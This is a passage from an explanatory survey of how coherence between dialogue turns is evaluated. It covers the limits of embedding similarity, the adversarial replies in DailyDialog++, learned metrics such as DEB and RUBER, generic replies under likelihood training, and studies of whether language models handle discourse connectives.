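According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity is mainly about topic and leaves out information such as negation. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are on the same topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a 44-word sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. With one of the sentences negated, the similarity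 was 0.98. This is a single example, and one small word has little weight in such a long sentence.

Embeddings do register some reversals of meaning. *MOLDCAST* (2026) describes a benchmark of human-written sentences from before and after an edit that reversed whether the sentence supported a claim. Given one version, plain cosine ranked the contradicting version above a paraphrase for only 1.2% of test queries. However, the edit changed a number in 61% of the queries and a name in 21%, and it added or removed a negation in only 1%, so the result is almost no evidence about "can" and "can't". A contradiction can also rank below a paraphrase and still have a very high similarity score.

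Vector similarity has a related problem with contrast. People write about catching and missing buses in much the same settings, so the vectors for "caught" and "missed" are probably close. If the first speaker missed a bus, "I caught mine" (contrast) and "I missed mine too" (similarity) are both coherent replies, so the measure does no harm here, but it can't distinguish the two relations.

Word overlap and similarity measures can miss causal links between turns, because a cause and its effect are often quite different events. Missing a bus leads to sleeping on a sofa only because buses stop at night and a stranded person needs a bed, and neither fact appears in the words. Similarity measures will still detect some causal links, because causes and effects appear in the same texts. As a reply to "I missed my bus," "You'll need a taxi" would probably score well because taxis and buses belong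 to the same subject, but "Taxis are yellow" might score about as well.

A more basic problem is that cosine similarity ignores the order of the turns, because cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a). "Where are you now?" followed by "At the bus station" makes sense and the reverse doesn't, but the cosine is the same. Averaging word vectors also discards the order of words within a turn. "The bus left before I arrived" and "I arrived before the bus left" contain the same six words, so with a fixed vector for each word their averages are identical and their cosine is 1, even though the speaker missed the bus in the first and had time to catch it in the second. Newer embedding models encode whole sentences and can distinguish the two, but the cosine between their embeddings is still symmetric.

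### The argument and the best reply to it

The case against these measures has four steps:

1. Overlap and similarity scores rise when two texts share words or subject matter.
2. A reply follows when a relation of meaning, or an action such as answering, links it to the previous turn.
3. Two turns can share words and subject matter without any such link, and can have the link while sharing neither.
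4. So an overlap or similarity score cannot settle whether a reply follows.

Word overlap measures shared words by definition, but how much embedding similarity reflects them depends on how the embeddings were trained. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to place valid replies near their contexts and misleading ones far away, and the resulting distances alone classified about 84% of replies correctly. The objection that similarity scores reward shared words therefore applies to general-purpose embeddings, not to cosine similarity itself.

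The definition of what makes a reply follow, which the rest of this subject relies on, is slightly too strict, since Lưu and Malamud found changes of topic that made sense for social reasons. Those cases are a further problem for similarity scores, because a new topic naturally differs from the old one.

One example of each kind is enough to support the third premise, and the replies about the red bus and the walk provide them. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), which describes how Amazon evaluated the chatbots in its Alexa Prize, gives an ordinary example. If a user asks what the chatbot thinks of the Mars mission, and it stays on topic by talking about space exploration but doesn't give the opinion the user asked for, the paper classes the reply as only weakly coherent.

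The argument shows that similarity scores can be wrong, but not how often they are. The best reply is that people who are making sense usually stay on the subject, so similarity and coherence tend to go together in practice.

Cervone and Riccardi (2020), in *Is this Dialogue Coherent?*, asked people to rate several candidates for the next turn at 1,000 points in transcribed phone calls, on a scale from 1 (not coherent) to 3 (coherent). The real next turn averaged 2.6, a turn from later in the same call 1.8, and a turn from a different call 1.4. Candidates that referred to things already mentioned in the call also tended to get higher ratings.

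A later turn from the same call usually has the right topic but was a response to something else. These turns scored 0.4 points higher than random turns, and the real next turns scored another 0.8 points higher. By this rough measure, topic accounts for a third of the difference between a random turn and the right one. The true share could be somewhat smaller, because some of the later turns will have fit by chance.

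Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, tested similarity on replies from four neural models. They measured the distance between each reply and the turn before it and compared it with ratings by five judges. A negative correlation therefore means that the judges preferred closer replies. The strongest correlation was −0.40 on film subtitles and −0.29 on Reddit conversations. Embedding scores that compared the same replies with a reference never had a correlation above 0.21. Comparing replies with the context worked better, but a correlation of −0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ratings.

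A signal of that strength is useful for cleaning large datasets, such as the millions of subtitle exchanges that Xu and colleagues filtered, where losing many good pairs is acceptable if it removes the ones on unrelated subjects. It is much less useful for judging one reply, or for comparing two chatbots that both stay on topic. As chatbots get better at staying on topic, similarity will detect a smaller share of their remaining errors.

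### Replies that share words on purpose

Testing the argument requires bad replies that resemble their contexts. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces DailyDialog++, a dataset that includes such replies, written by people. It extends an existing collection of everyday English conversations and has 19,071 contexts with five valid replies each. For 11,429 of those contexts, it also has five of these adversarial replies.

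For the valid replies, Sai and colleagues told the writers to avoid stock phrases such as "Okay" and to use at least eight to ten words. For the adversarial replies, writers picked words from the context and used either those words or related ones, such as synonyms, antonyms and homonyms. Two other people checked each adversarial reply and removed or changed any that might pass as valid, and one more person made a final check.

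In one context, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and calls it a piece of cake, and the other speaker doubts it. A valid reply is "Start your timer, here we go." One adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute", and another offers a piece of cake before the gym. Both adversarial replies reuse words from the context but don't make sense as responses to it.

Sai and colleagues began with an easier test, separating valid replies from random ones taken from other conversations. Each context had five of each, so guessing would be right half the time. For each reference-based score, they chose the cut-off that gave the fewest errors on separate validation data. With one reference reply, accuracy was 51% for BLEU-4, 61% for BLEU-1 and 64% for BERTScore. With four references, it rose to about 70% for BLEU-1 and 69% for BERTScore, but only 54% for BLEU-4.

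Even on random replies, most of which were unrelated to the conversation, BLEU-4 with one reference was barely better than chance. More references help because they cover more of the possible good replies, but they can't cover them all.

Random replies also sometimes fail as bad examples. When people checked 500 of them, 5% fit their new context. If that rate holds throughout the test, a perfect judge would score about 97.5%.

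The adversarial replies reuse words from the context, which can fool measures that compare a reply with its context. Reference-based scores never use the context, so this does not fool them directly. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) notes that they still correlate only weakly with human ratings on adversarial data. They can fail at both the easy task and the hard one because they compare the reply with a reference instead of the context.

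Sai and colleagues built DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT) to test whether a model that uses the context would do better. DEB is a learned metric that processes the context and reply together and outputs the probability that the reply is a valid next turn. They trained it first on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments and then on DailyDialog++, using random replies as the bad examples both times.

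DEB separated valid replies from random ones with 88% accuracy, far ahead of every reference-based score. Its accuracy fell to 67% at separating valid replies from adversarial ones, which people had written to be wrong. It accepted 87.9% of the valid replies but rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial ones.

A separate experiment suggests that DEB had been relying largely on topic. Sai and colleagues found that it still accepted 60% of valid replies after they reversed the word order, and 60% after they deleted everything except the nouns. A list of nouns can be on topic, but it can hardly give a reason, draw a contrast or answer most questions.

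### Training on the adversarial replies

Sai and colleagues then trained DEB on the adversarial replies too, and its accuracy on them rose to 93%.

| Bad replies used in DEB's final training | Accuracy, valid against random | Accuracy, valid against adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial only | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The recovery shows that DEB's failure came from its training examples. The context and reply contained enough information to separate the two kinds of reply, and a model of DEB's size could use it. When all the bad replies in training are random, a metric can reject them by topic alone, so training does little to teach it anything else.

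Adding only 1% of the adversarial data to training, or 500 replies to 100 contexts, raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. The missing skill may be easy to teach, but it is equally possible that the adversarial replies share a superficial feature that is easy to spot.

The adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the valid ones 10.1, so a program could tell them apart better than chance by counting words, without using the context. Each adversarial reply also had to borrow words from its context, so a metric could learn to treat borrowed words as a bad sign. Such a metric would reject "The last bus home is red" for its borrowed words rather than its incoherence. It would also reject "You missed the last bus again?", which does follow from the context.

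Other learned metrics behaved as if they had learned something similar. When Sai and colleagues trained RUBER-Large on adversarial replies alone, it reached 90% on those but fell from 82% to 64% on random ones. A metric that had learned what makes a reply follow would also have rejected random replies, whereas one that had learned to reject borrowed words would accept them, because they borrow none.

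DEB lost only two points on random replies in the same test. Its accuracy on adversarial replies was ten points higher when training also included random ones. This suggests that DEB did more than memorise quirks of the adversarial set, although the larger number of training examples might account for the gain.

The 93% was measured on new contexts, but the replies were written by people following the same instructions. It does not show how DEB would handle chatbots' mistakes, which are not deliberately written to reuse words from the context. DEB had trouble even with random replies outside the dataset it was trained on. Without further training, its accuracy was 83% on Twitter conversations, 79% on chats between people playing invented characters, and 63% on conversations about films.

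A stronger test would match the two kinds of reply for length and include valid replies that reuse the context's words. It would also include a copy of the metric trained on replies without their contexts. If that copy scored nearly as high, DEB's 93% would depend little on whether each reply follows from its context.

Results from large language models suggest that the two kinds of reply differ in more than the way they were written. Zhao and colleagues tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on the DailyDialog++ replies without training them for the task. GPT-4 correctly rejected 97.4% of the adversarial replies, Claude 3 96.1% and Gemini 95.1%. The dataset had been public for years, so parts of it may have been in the models' training data, but that seems unlikely to explain figures this high.

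The models' mistakes were mostly rejections of valid replies. GPT-4 accepted only 80.4% of the valid replies, and the older GPT-3.5 only 59.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of replies that can fit one context. By their account, GPT-4 was rarely misled by words that a reply shared with the context.

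## Why models keep the topic and lose the relation

Some sequence-to-sequence models have answered "What's your name" with "I like it". *An Auto-Encoder Matching Model for Learning Utterance-Level Semantic Dependency in Dialogue Generation* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of a reply with little bearing on its input. Researchers have proposed at least four causes: likelihood training favours replies that would fit almost anything, the models make little use of the context, relations between turns are mostly unmarked and take knowledge of the world to infer, and developers have selected and rewarded replies for resembling the context. Most of the evidence comes from models built between 2015 and 2020, and some of it applies to today's chatbots much better than the rest.

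### Likelihood training and generic replies

Training a sequence-to-sequence model maximises the probability it assigns to the replies in its training data. Greedy decoding or beam search then looks for the most probable reply to each new message. Both steps are reasonable, but together they favour replies that have almost no content.

Suppose people answer "I missed the last bus home" in eleven ways. Ten are specific, such as "You can sleep on our sofa" and "So you had to walk?", and each has a probability of 0.08. The eleventh is "I don't know", with a probability of 0.2. People give a specific reply 80% of the time. But if a model that has learned these probabilities perfectly always picks the most likely reply, it will say "I don't know" every time, because each specific reply has a probability of only 0.08. If it sampled replies in proportion to their probabilities, it would give a specific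 one as often as people do.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports this pattern in a network trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For "How old are you?", the network ranked "I don't know" first, "I'm fine" second and "Twenty-five" much lower. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for one phrase.

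Their remedy was to score a reply T to a message S by

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The second term measures how likely the reply is regardless of the message, and λ sets how much that likelihood lowers the reply's score. In the bus example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 5% of all replies in the data and each specific reply makes up 0.1%. "I don't know" is then 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 times as likely after this turn as it is in general, while each specific reply is 0.08 / 0.001 = 80 times as likely. With λ = 1, each specific reply therefore scores higher than "I don't know".

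Li and colleagues did not change training and used the formula only to choose replies. It sometimes chose ungrammatical ones, because subtracting a reply's general probability penalises fluent sentences as well as dull ones. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. Another version generated a long list of candidate replies and ranked them partly by how well the message could be predicted from each one. On Twitter data, this version raised the number of different word pairs per word of output from 0.107 to 0.270.

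In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether having many possible replies is enough to make a model bland. They compared dialogue with translation, where the input largely fixes what the output should mean. Their English-to-German model's output averaged 98.9% of the length of human translations, while a dialogue model of the same design averaged 81.3% of the length of human replies. They then shuffled the translation data so that a growing share of the English sentences were paired with random German ones. The output became shorter and used a smaller set of more common words. With every pair shuffled, it averaged 74.0% of the length of human translations.

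Shuffling imitates dialogue only crudely, because a random German sentence is not a plausible translation, whereas all ten specific replies fit the message about the missed bus. Even with three quarters of the pairs shuffled, the output was still 92.6% of the human length. The dialogue model also had far less training data than the translation model, 221,000 examples against 5.8 million, which may explain part of its shortfall. Wei and colleagues claim only that the many possible replies could be one cause of the shortfall.

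The bus example assumes that the model has the probabilities right and blames the way it chooses. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*, argue that the probabilities are wrong too, because the training loss hardly penalises one sort of mistake. Likelihood training amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of replies, Pᵣ, and the model's, P_g. For a post X it is a sum over every possible reply Y:

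KL = Σ Pᵣ(Y | X) · log( Pᵣ(Y | X) / P_g(Y | X) )

Each term is weighted by the true probability of the reply, so the term is large when people often give a reply that the model almost never gives. The term is zero for any reply that people never give, however often the model gives it.

Bad replies still raise a model's divergence, because its probabilities must add up to one and any probability it gives to bad replies is taken from good ones. But the increase is small. Suppose a model gives 10% of its probability to replies that nobody would give and is otherwise perfect. Its divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Another model gives only sensible replies, but it assigns a probability of 0.0001 to one that people give 10% of the time. Its divergence is about 0.60, more than five times as large. The first model's divergence is the same whether its bad replies are bland, off-topic, or full of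 the right words, like "My last home had a bus in the garden".

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for wrong probabilities is weak. In a collection of Weibo posts, only 0.4% of a model's replies matched a reply to the same post in the data, or 14% counting near-matches. But the data contain only a few of the many possible replies to each post, so a good new reply counts as a miss. "I'm fine" as an answer to "How old are you?" is better evidence, because hardly anyone would say it. The subtitles may partly explain that answer, though, because a line in them is often not a reply to the line before.

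The two explanations lead to different predictions about sampling. It should fix the problem if only the choice of reply is at fault, but it will still produce bad replies if the probabilities are wrong.

Today's chatbots usually sample their answers, but the answers can still be very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

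Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this proves. Of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, but the set also contained 36 other comparisons, from a pickpocket to a glacier. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were also above 0.8. Answers from Jiang and colleagues' models exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team measured how much people's answers would vary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting alone increased variety.

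However large the effect is, a river metaphor does what the user asked, unlike "I don't know". A pull towards the most common answer is therefore a poor explanation for why a recent chatbot's reply fails to follow from the previous turn, although these studies used single requests rather than conversations.

### Weak use of the context

A reply can follow from the previous turn only if that turn affects what the model generates. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested for this effect in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They trained three kinds of model on ordinary conversations and then, at test time only, changed the earlier turns in ten ways, such as shuffling the words or deleting the nouns. For each change, they measured how much worse the model became at predicting the real reply.

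They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. A large rise means the model had been using whatever the change destroyed. The table shows results on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations.

| Change to the context | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
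| Last turn removed | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Order of turns shuffled | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Words shuffled within every turn | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| All nouns removed | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| All verbs removed | +0.87 | +1.37 | +0.63 |

Shuffling every word raised the transformer's perplexity by about half a percent, and deleting the nouns raised it 17 times as much. This fits a model that keeps the topic and loses the relation, because the nouns in a turn largely give its subject, while word order helps to show who did what to whom. In another dataset, made up of conversations between people playing invented characters, shuffling the words raised perplexity by only 0.01.

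In one example from the recurrent network with attention, a customer tells a shop assistant that they want to buy a silk coat, and the assistant points out some handmade ones. The model's next turn was "How much is it?", and it gave the same reply when the words of every turn were scrambled. The reply makes sense in the shop, but a model could guess it from "buy" and "coat" alone.

It is unclear how much perplexity should rise when the last turn is removed. Much of a reply is hard to predict from any context, so even an ideal model's perplexity might rise only modestly. Scrambling the words also removes less information than it seems to, since most people could work out what "home I last the bus missed" means and reply to it. Still, a model that has never seen scrambled text and predicts almost as well from it as from normal text is probably not relying much on word order.

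Lowe suggests in *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots* that one reason models make weak use of context is that too little capacity encourages them to capture mostly short-range dependencies. Luo and colleagues blame attention, which lets a model weight particular input words as it generates each output word. Attention suits translation, where most output words correspond to input words. But if someone says "Try not to take on more than you can handle" and the reply is "You are right", no word in the reply corresponds to a word in the input, and the two turns are linked by their overall meanings.

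To capture that link, Luo and colleagues trained one network to represent whole inputs, another to represent whole replies, and a third to map the first representation to the second. Annotators scored replies to 100 inputs from 1 to 10 for coherence, which here meant relevance to the input. The ordinary sequence-to-sequence model averaged 3.51, and adding attention lowered this to 3.30. The new model averaged 4.18, or 4.97 with attention. The ranking supports their argument, although a score of about 5 out of 10 is poor.

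All of these models were tiny by today's standards. Sankar and colleagues' transformer had two layers, and they report that a larger one overfitted their data. Larger models are sensitive to word order. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) gave 17 openly available language models sentences about invented events, such as "blicketbash occurred before gextravaganza", and asked which event started first. Swapping the names reverses the answer without changing the set of words, so a model that ignored word order would be right half the time. The models generally did better than that. Some may have used the shortcut of always picking the event named first, which gives the right answer for 92.5% of the sentences with "before" and similar connectives, but that shortcut also depends on word order.

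### Unmarked relations and knowledge of the world

Most sensible replies in the missed bus example contain no connective, so a model has to infer the relation, often with knowledge that neither turn states. Brubaker and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers Dubai to New York and hates snowy winters. The second fact explains the first only to a reader who knows that Dubai has no snow.

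In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) measured how well two models handled such links: the smallest GPT-2, a general language model, and the medium-sized DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. They computed each token's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gives it after all the preceding text, and averaged this over a passage. A model passed an item if the incoherent version had the higher average surprisal, so guessing would score 0.5.

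In one test, each short story came with a right ending and a wrong one. In one story, the narrator goes dancing with friends, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The right ending has the friends ask the narrator to stay home the next weekend, while the wrong one has them keep inviting the narrator for being so much fun. Both endings are about the same friends and outings, so the topic gives little help in choosing between them. GPT-2 scored 0.61 and DialoGPT 0.57. On sentences that require common sense to work out what a phrase refers to, the models scored between 0.53 and 0.59.

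These scores are consistent with models of that period lacking the necessary knowledge, but they do not show that the missing connectives were a barrier. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it can learn that people who miss a bus may take a taxi, walk or end up on a sofa, even if the text never names the relation. If lack of knowledge is the main limit, larger models trained on more text should do better.

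Brubaker and colleagues' results support this. In their main test, which used sentences linking invented things such as "wugs" and "daxes" to properties, larger models did no better overall than smaller ones. When the sentences were about real things, such as mangoes and kale, accuracy generally rose with size. The gain from size therefore seems to come mainly from knowing more about the world. GPT-4's success in rejecting the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++ is consistent with this. Lack of knowledge probably explains few of the failures of today's largest models on everyday subjects.

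### Rewarding similarity

Developers have also built a preference for topical similarity directly into their systems. SlugBot's final ranking favoured replies that shared words with the context, and Xu and colleagues used a cosine threshold to filter their training data. Zhang and colleagues made similarity a training objective.

They began with a model trained by likelihood and then applied reinforcement learning. The model generates a reply G to a post X and receives a reward r(X, G), and training shifts probability towards replies with high rewards so as to raise the average:

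J = E[ r(X, G) ]

One study tested four rewards. The simplest was the cosine between the averaged word vectors of the post and the reply. Two came from models trained to rank real replies above random ones. The last came from a second sequence-to-sequence model, which estimated how likely the post was given the reply.

They justified the cosine with a small study in which three annotators graded generated replies to 300 posts.

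| Grade | Description | Average cosine with the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not fluent, or logically wrong | 0.602 |
| 2 | Fluent but unrelated | 0.574 |
| 3 | Weakly related and commonplace | 0.603 |
| 4 | Strongly related | 0.621 |
| 5 | Strongly related and like a real person's reply | 0.664 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity agrees with human judgment, but this holds only from grade 2 upwards. The illogical or garbled replies in grade 1 have almost exactly the same average similarity as the dull replies in grade 3, and a higher average than the unrelated replies.

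The effects of training with this reward match the weakness. On Weibo posts, 50.8% of replies were strongly related (grades 4 and 5), up from 36.4% for the same kind of model trained only by likelihood. Grade 1 replies fell only from 14.0% to 11.6%. On film subtitles, strongly related replies rose from 28.2% to 41.8%, and grade 1 replies rose from 3.6% to 5.5%. Grade 1 mixes bad grammar with bad logic, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a reward that helps replies stay on topic and does little else.

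Training with a learned reward can also go wrong. One dialogue model, trained with a matching model as its reward, replied "Wade, Wade, Wade" to a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade. The matching model had learned from random bad replies, which can usually be rejected by topic alone. That probably explains why repeating the name earned a high reward.

Rewarding similarity to the post can still help when a model often loses the subject altogether. The likelihood-trained model gave fluent but unrelated replies to 35.6% of the Weibo posts. The cosine reward cut this to 28.0% and raised the average grade from 2.78 to 3.08. The reward based on predicting the post from the reply did better, with an average grade of 3.30. It has an advantage over the cosine because it depends on the direction of the exchange. It also favours specific replies, since a reply that would fit any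 post gives little help in predicting this one.

Developers of current chatbots mostly use a different reward, a model trained on people's choices between answers. If people mark down replies that do not follow from the previous turn, this reward should discourage such replies directly. Jiang and colleagues compared reward models with ratings by 25 people per example and found that the models matched the ratings less well where the raters disagreed with one another. This weakness differs from favouring a shared topic, and it would matter most for questions of taste.

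### Whether language models recognise the relations

Beyer and colleagues also tested turn order. They shuffled every turn of a conversation except the last and checked whether the model then gave the last turn a lower probability. GPT-2 did so in 72% of cases. DialoGPT, which had extra training on conversations, did so in 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two models differ in size too, which makes them hard to compare. Some last turns still made sense after the shuffle, so a perfect score was probably out of reach.

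Another test changed one connective in a passage from the European Parliament's debates and measured the surprisal of the words after it. GPT-2 did very well when "since" meant "from that time on", scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 depending on which connective replaced it. Its scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 when "since" meant "because", and from 0.28 to 0.80 when "as" meant "because". The 0.28 came from replacing "as" with "since", which can mean the same thing, so there was no reason for the words that followed to become more surprising.

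Beyer and colleagues report averages of 0.66 and 0.52 for the two causal uses. The scores in their table average 0.78 and 0.61, and the lower figures seem to come from counting a blank cell as zero. Either way, the small GPT-2 was less reliable on causal connectives than on temporal "since".

The DialoGPT test closest to conversation used pairs of conflicting statements, such as "i am a nurse" and "i am a kindergarten teacher", which are at least odd coming from one person but fine coming from two. In 59% of 4,041 pairs, DialoGPT assigned the second statement a lower probability when it came from the same speaker than when it came from a different one. Some of the pairs do not really conflict, which lowers the score a model could reach, but 59% is still a weak preference.

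Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the parts of a model that handle relations. They gave GPT-2 medium the start of a sentence, a connective and two possible endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so", and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". Only the connective changes, so the model can't get both right unless the connective affects its choice.

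They then traced how the connective affected the model's prediction. They ran the model on the version with "but", replaced the signal along one internal connection with the signal from the version with "so", and estimated how far this moved the model towards the canteen visit. They repeated this for every connection and ranked the connections by estimated effect. Restoring about 200 of the top-ranked connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, recovered about 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending. A random set of the same size recovered almost nothing, and a set known to handle a different task, working out who receives an object in a story, levelled off at about 50%.

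The finding is good evidence that the model used something specific to relations, and not just a general ability to predict what comes next. The connections found with newspaper text also worked on chat between players of a board game, though less well at first. But Miao and Kan first trained the model on examples of the same task, after which it was right about 80% of the time, so part of what they found could have come from that training. Another language model wrote the alternative endings, and they checked only 40 by hand. The model did worst on the contingency and comparison classes, which agrees with the weaker causal scores in Beyer and colleagues' test.

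Brubaker and colleagues ran a more demanding test, of whether a model can learn something new from a connective. If someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", wugs must be leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion through a concession, in which an expectation is cancelled. Because the words are invented, a model can't answer from general knowledge. The full test contains 8,880 prompts, and guessing would be right half the time.

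Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least five points above chance on both kinds of causal connective, but only one scored above 75% on both. All 17 performed at chance on concession. This gap matters for conversation because concession is the relation between a missed last bus and the reply "The trains run until two." Accuracy on concession improved when the test used real things instead of invented ones ("wugs"), but less than on the other relations.

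The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the failure on concession may not extend to them. The test is also harder than ordinary conversation, where people seldom have to work out what a wug is from one sentence. But it does show that a model can use "although" fluently about familiar things without a general grasp of what the word implies.

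### Producing a reply that bears a relation

In all of these tests, the model judged text that somebody else had written. To reply, a model has to choose among everything it could say, one token at a time. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. It might rank "So you can't get home tonight" above "So you can get home tonight" and still offer a fact about the colour of the bus when it has to write its own reply. Or it might produce a good reply about buses because its training data contained thousands of similar exchanges, and then fail on the same relation between unfamiliar things.

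*Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2* (Ko and Li, 2020) tested whether GPT-2's connectives fit the sentences it wrote. Ko and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations between people playing invented characters and collected about 1,200 of its sentences that contained a connective. They hid the connective, and five people chose the kind that best fitted the gap or said that the two halves were unrelated. Where at least three people agreed, GPT-2 had used a connective of the same kind 81.5% of the time. When GPT-2 without fine-tuning continued the first halves of human sentences, it matched people 74.9% of the time.

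How well GPT-2 did depended on how obvious the relation was:

| People who agreed on the relation | GPT-2 trained on conversations | GPT-2 without that training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 64.3% | 53.2% |

Ko and Li conclude that GPT-2 captures obvious relations and struggles with those that take more inference. But where only three of the five people agreed, GPT-2's connective may sometimes have been a reasonable minority choice.

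Cause was the weakest relation again. In the conversation-trained model's sentences, people saw a causal or conditional link 70 times, but GPT-2 had marked it with a suitable connective only 30 times. It had usually written "and" or "but" instead. For contrast relations, it matched people's judgments 312 times out of 358.

GPT-2 also overused the most common connectives. About 11% of the human replies in its training data contained one of the eleven connectives that Ko and Li tracked, compared with 26% of its own replies. "And" and "but" account for about nine tenths of the increase, while "because" appeared in roughly one reply in 220 in both sets of replies. This resembles the tendency towards generic replies, since the model favours connectives that fit almost anywhere.

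Part of the difficulty is that GPT-2 generates text in order, so it has to choose "because" before it has written the reason. Ko and Li trained another model to replace the connectives after seeing the text on both sides of them. Agreement with people rose from 74.9% to 80.4% for the GPT-2 without conversation training, but only from 81.5% to 82.9% for the one with it. Replacing a connective can relabel a relation, but it cannot create one between two pieces of text that are unrelated.

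Both halves of each sentence came from a single turn, so even this study did not test whether a reply was related to what the other speaker had said. One speaker can write "I missed the bus because I stayed late" in a single train of thought, but replying "You stayed for one more drink" requires finding a cause for someone else's situation.

### What later training changed

Strong evidence shows that pretraining on large amounts of text improved dialogue. Ko and Li asked people to choose between replies from their GPT-2 and from SpaceFusion, a leading recurrent model that they had trained on the same conversations. People chose GPT-2's reply 45.5% of the time and SpaceFusion's 16.9%, with the rest tied. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Google's Meena, which was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, scored much closer to humans on making sense and being specific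 than the other chatbots compared.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining, since the systems also differed in design. Both also measured more than whether a reply follows from the previous turn. In Ko and Li's comparison, people chose the better reply, and Meena's score combined making sense with being specific. Humans averaged only 86% on that combined score, mainly because people are often unspecific. General replies can still be good, such as "Oh no" to someone who has missed a bus, and a chatbot that never gave them would seem odd.

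Brubaker and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without instruction tuning and found no overall difference in what the models could infer from connectives. A 14-billion-parameter model with extra training on worked-out reasoning did better than its ordinary and instruction-tuned versions on every relation except concession. Some of its lead may come from writing out its reasoning before answering, while the other versions had to answer immediately.

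Preference tuning is harder to assess. The developers trained the instruction-tuned versions of these models on both instructions and preferences between answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The comparison also measures recognition, whereas preference tuning mainly aims to change what a model writes. Jiang and colleagues could not say why different models' answers converge, because the companies keep the details of their training private. Testing whether preference tuning makes replies follow better would require people to judge one model's replies to the same turns before and after the tuning.

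## Metrics trained to tell real replies from false ones

Paying people to judge every reply is slow and expensive, so researchers have trained models to do the scoring. These learned metrics are trained on examples of replies that follow from their context and replies that do not. Human conversations supply plenty of replies that follow, because almost every turn is a real reply to the one before. Replies that do not follow, called negative replies, are harder to find, so researchers usually make them by taking a reply from another conversation.

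This method requires no written definition of coherence. The metric learns whatever separates true next turns from the negative replies, so its coherence scores depend heavily on which negatives its developers chose.

### Training RUBER on random replies

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2018), in *RUBER*, describe a metric that combines two scores. One is the cosine between the reply and a reference reply. The other comes from a neural network that compares the reply with the post it answers and needs no reference. They trained the network on 1.45 million posts and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum, by repeating these steps:

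1. Take a post q and the reply r that someone really gave to it.
2. Draw another reply, r⁻, at random from the training data. This is called negative sampling.
3. Turn each of the three texts into a vector with a recurrent network.
4. Combine the vectors of q and r, together with the number qᵀMr, into a score s(q, r) between 0 and 1, and do the same for q and r⁻. M is a grid of weights that the network learns.
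5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is

J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

Δ is the margin by which the true reply should outscore the random one, and Tao and colleagues set it to 0.05. Suppose the post is "I missed the last bus home", the true reply is "You can sleep on our sofa" and the random reply is "Add the onions first". If the network scores them 0.60 and 0.58, the loss is 0.05 − 0.60 + 0.58 = 0.03, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and this pair no longer affects training.

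Unlike cosine similarity, qᵀMr can change when the two turns swap places, so the network could in principle learn that a question comes before its answer. To test the metric, Tao and colleagues had nine volunteers rate 300 replies as bad, borderline or good. They then applied the metric, without retraining, to 150 replies from another forum, Tieba.

| Pearson correlation with ratings | Retrieved replies, Douban | Generated replies, Douban | Generated replies, Tieba |
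|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
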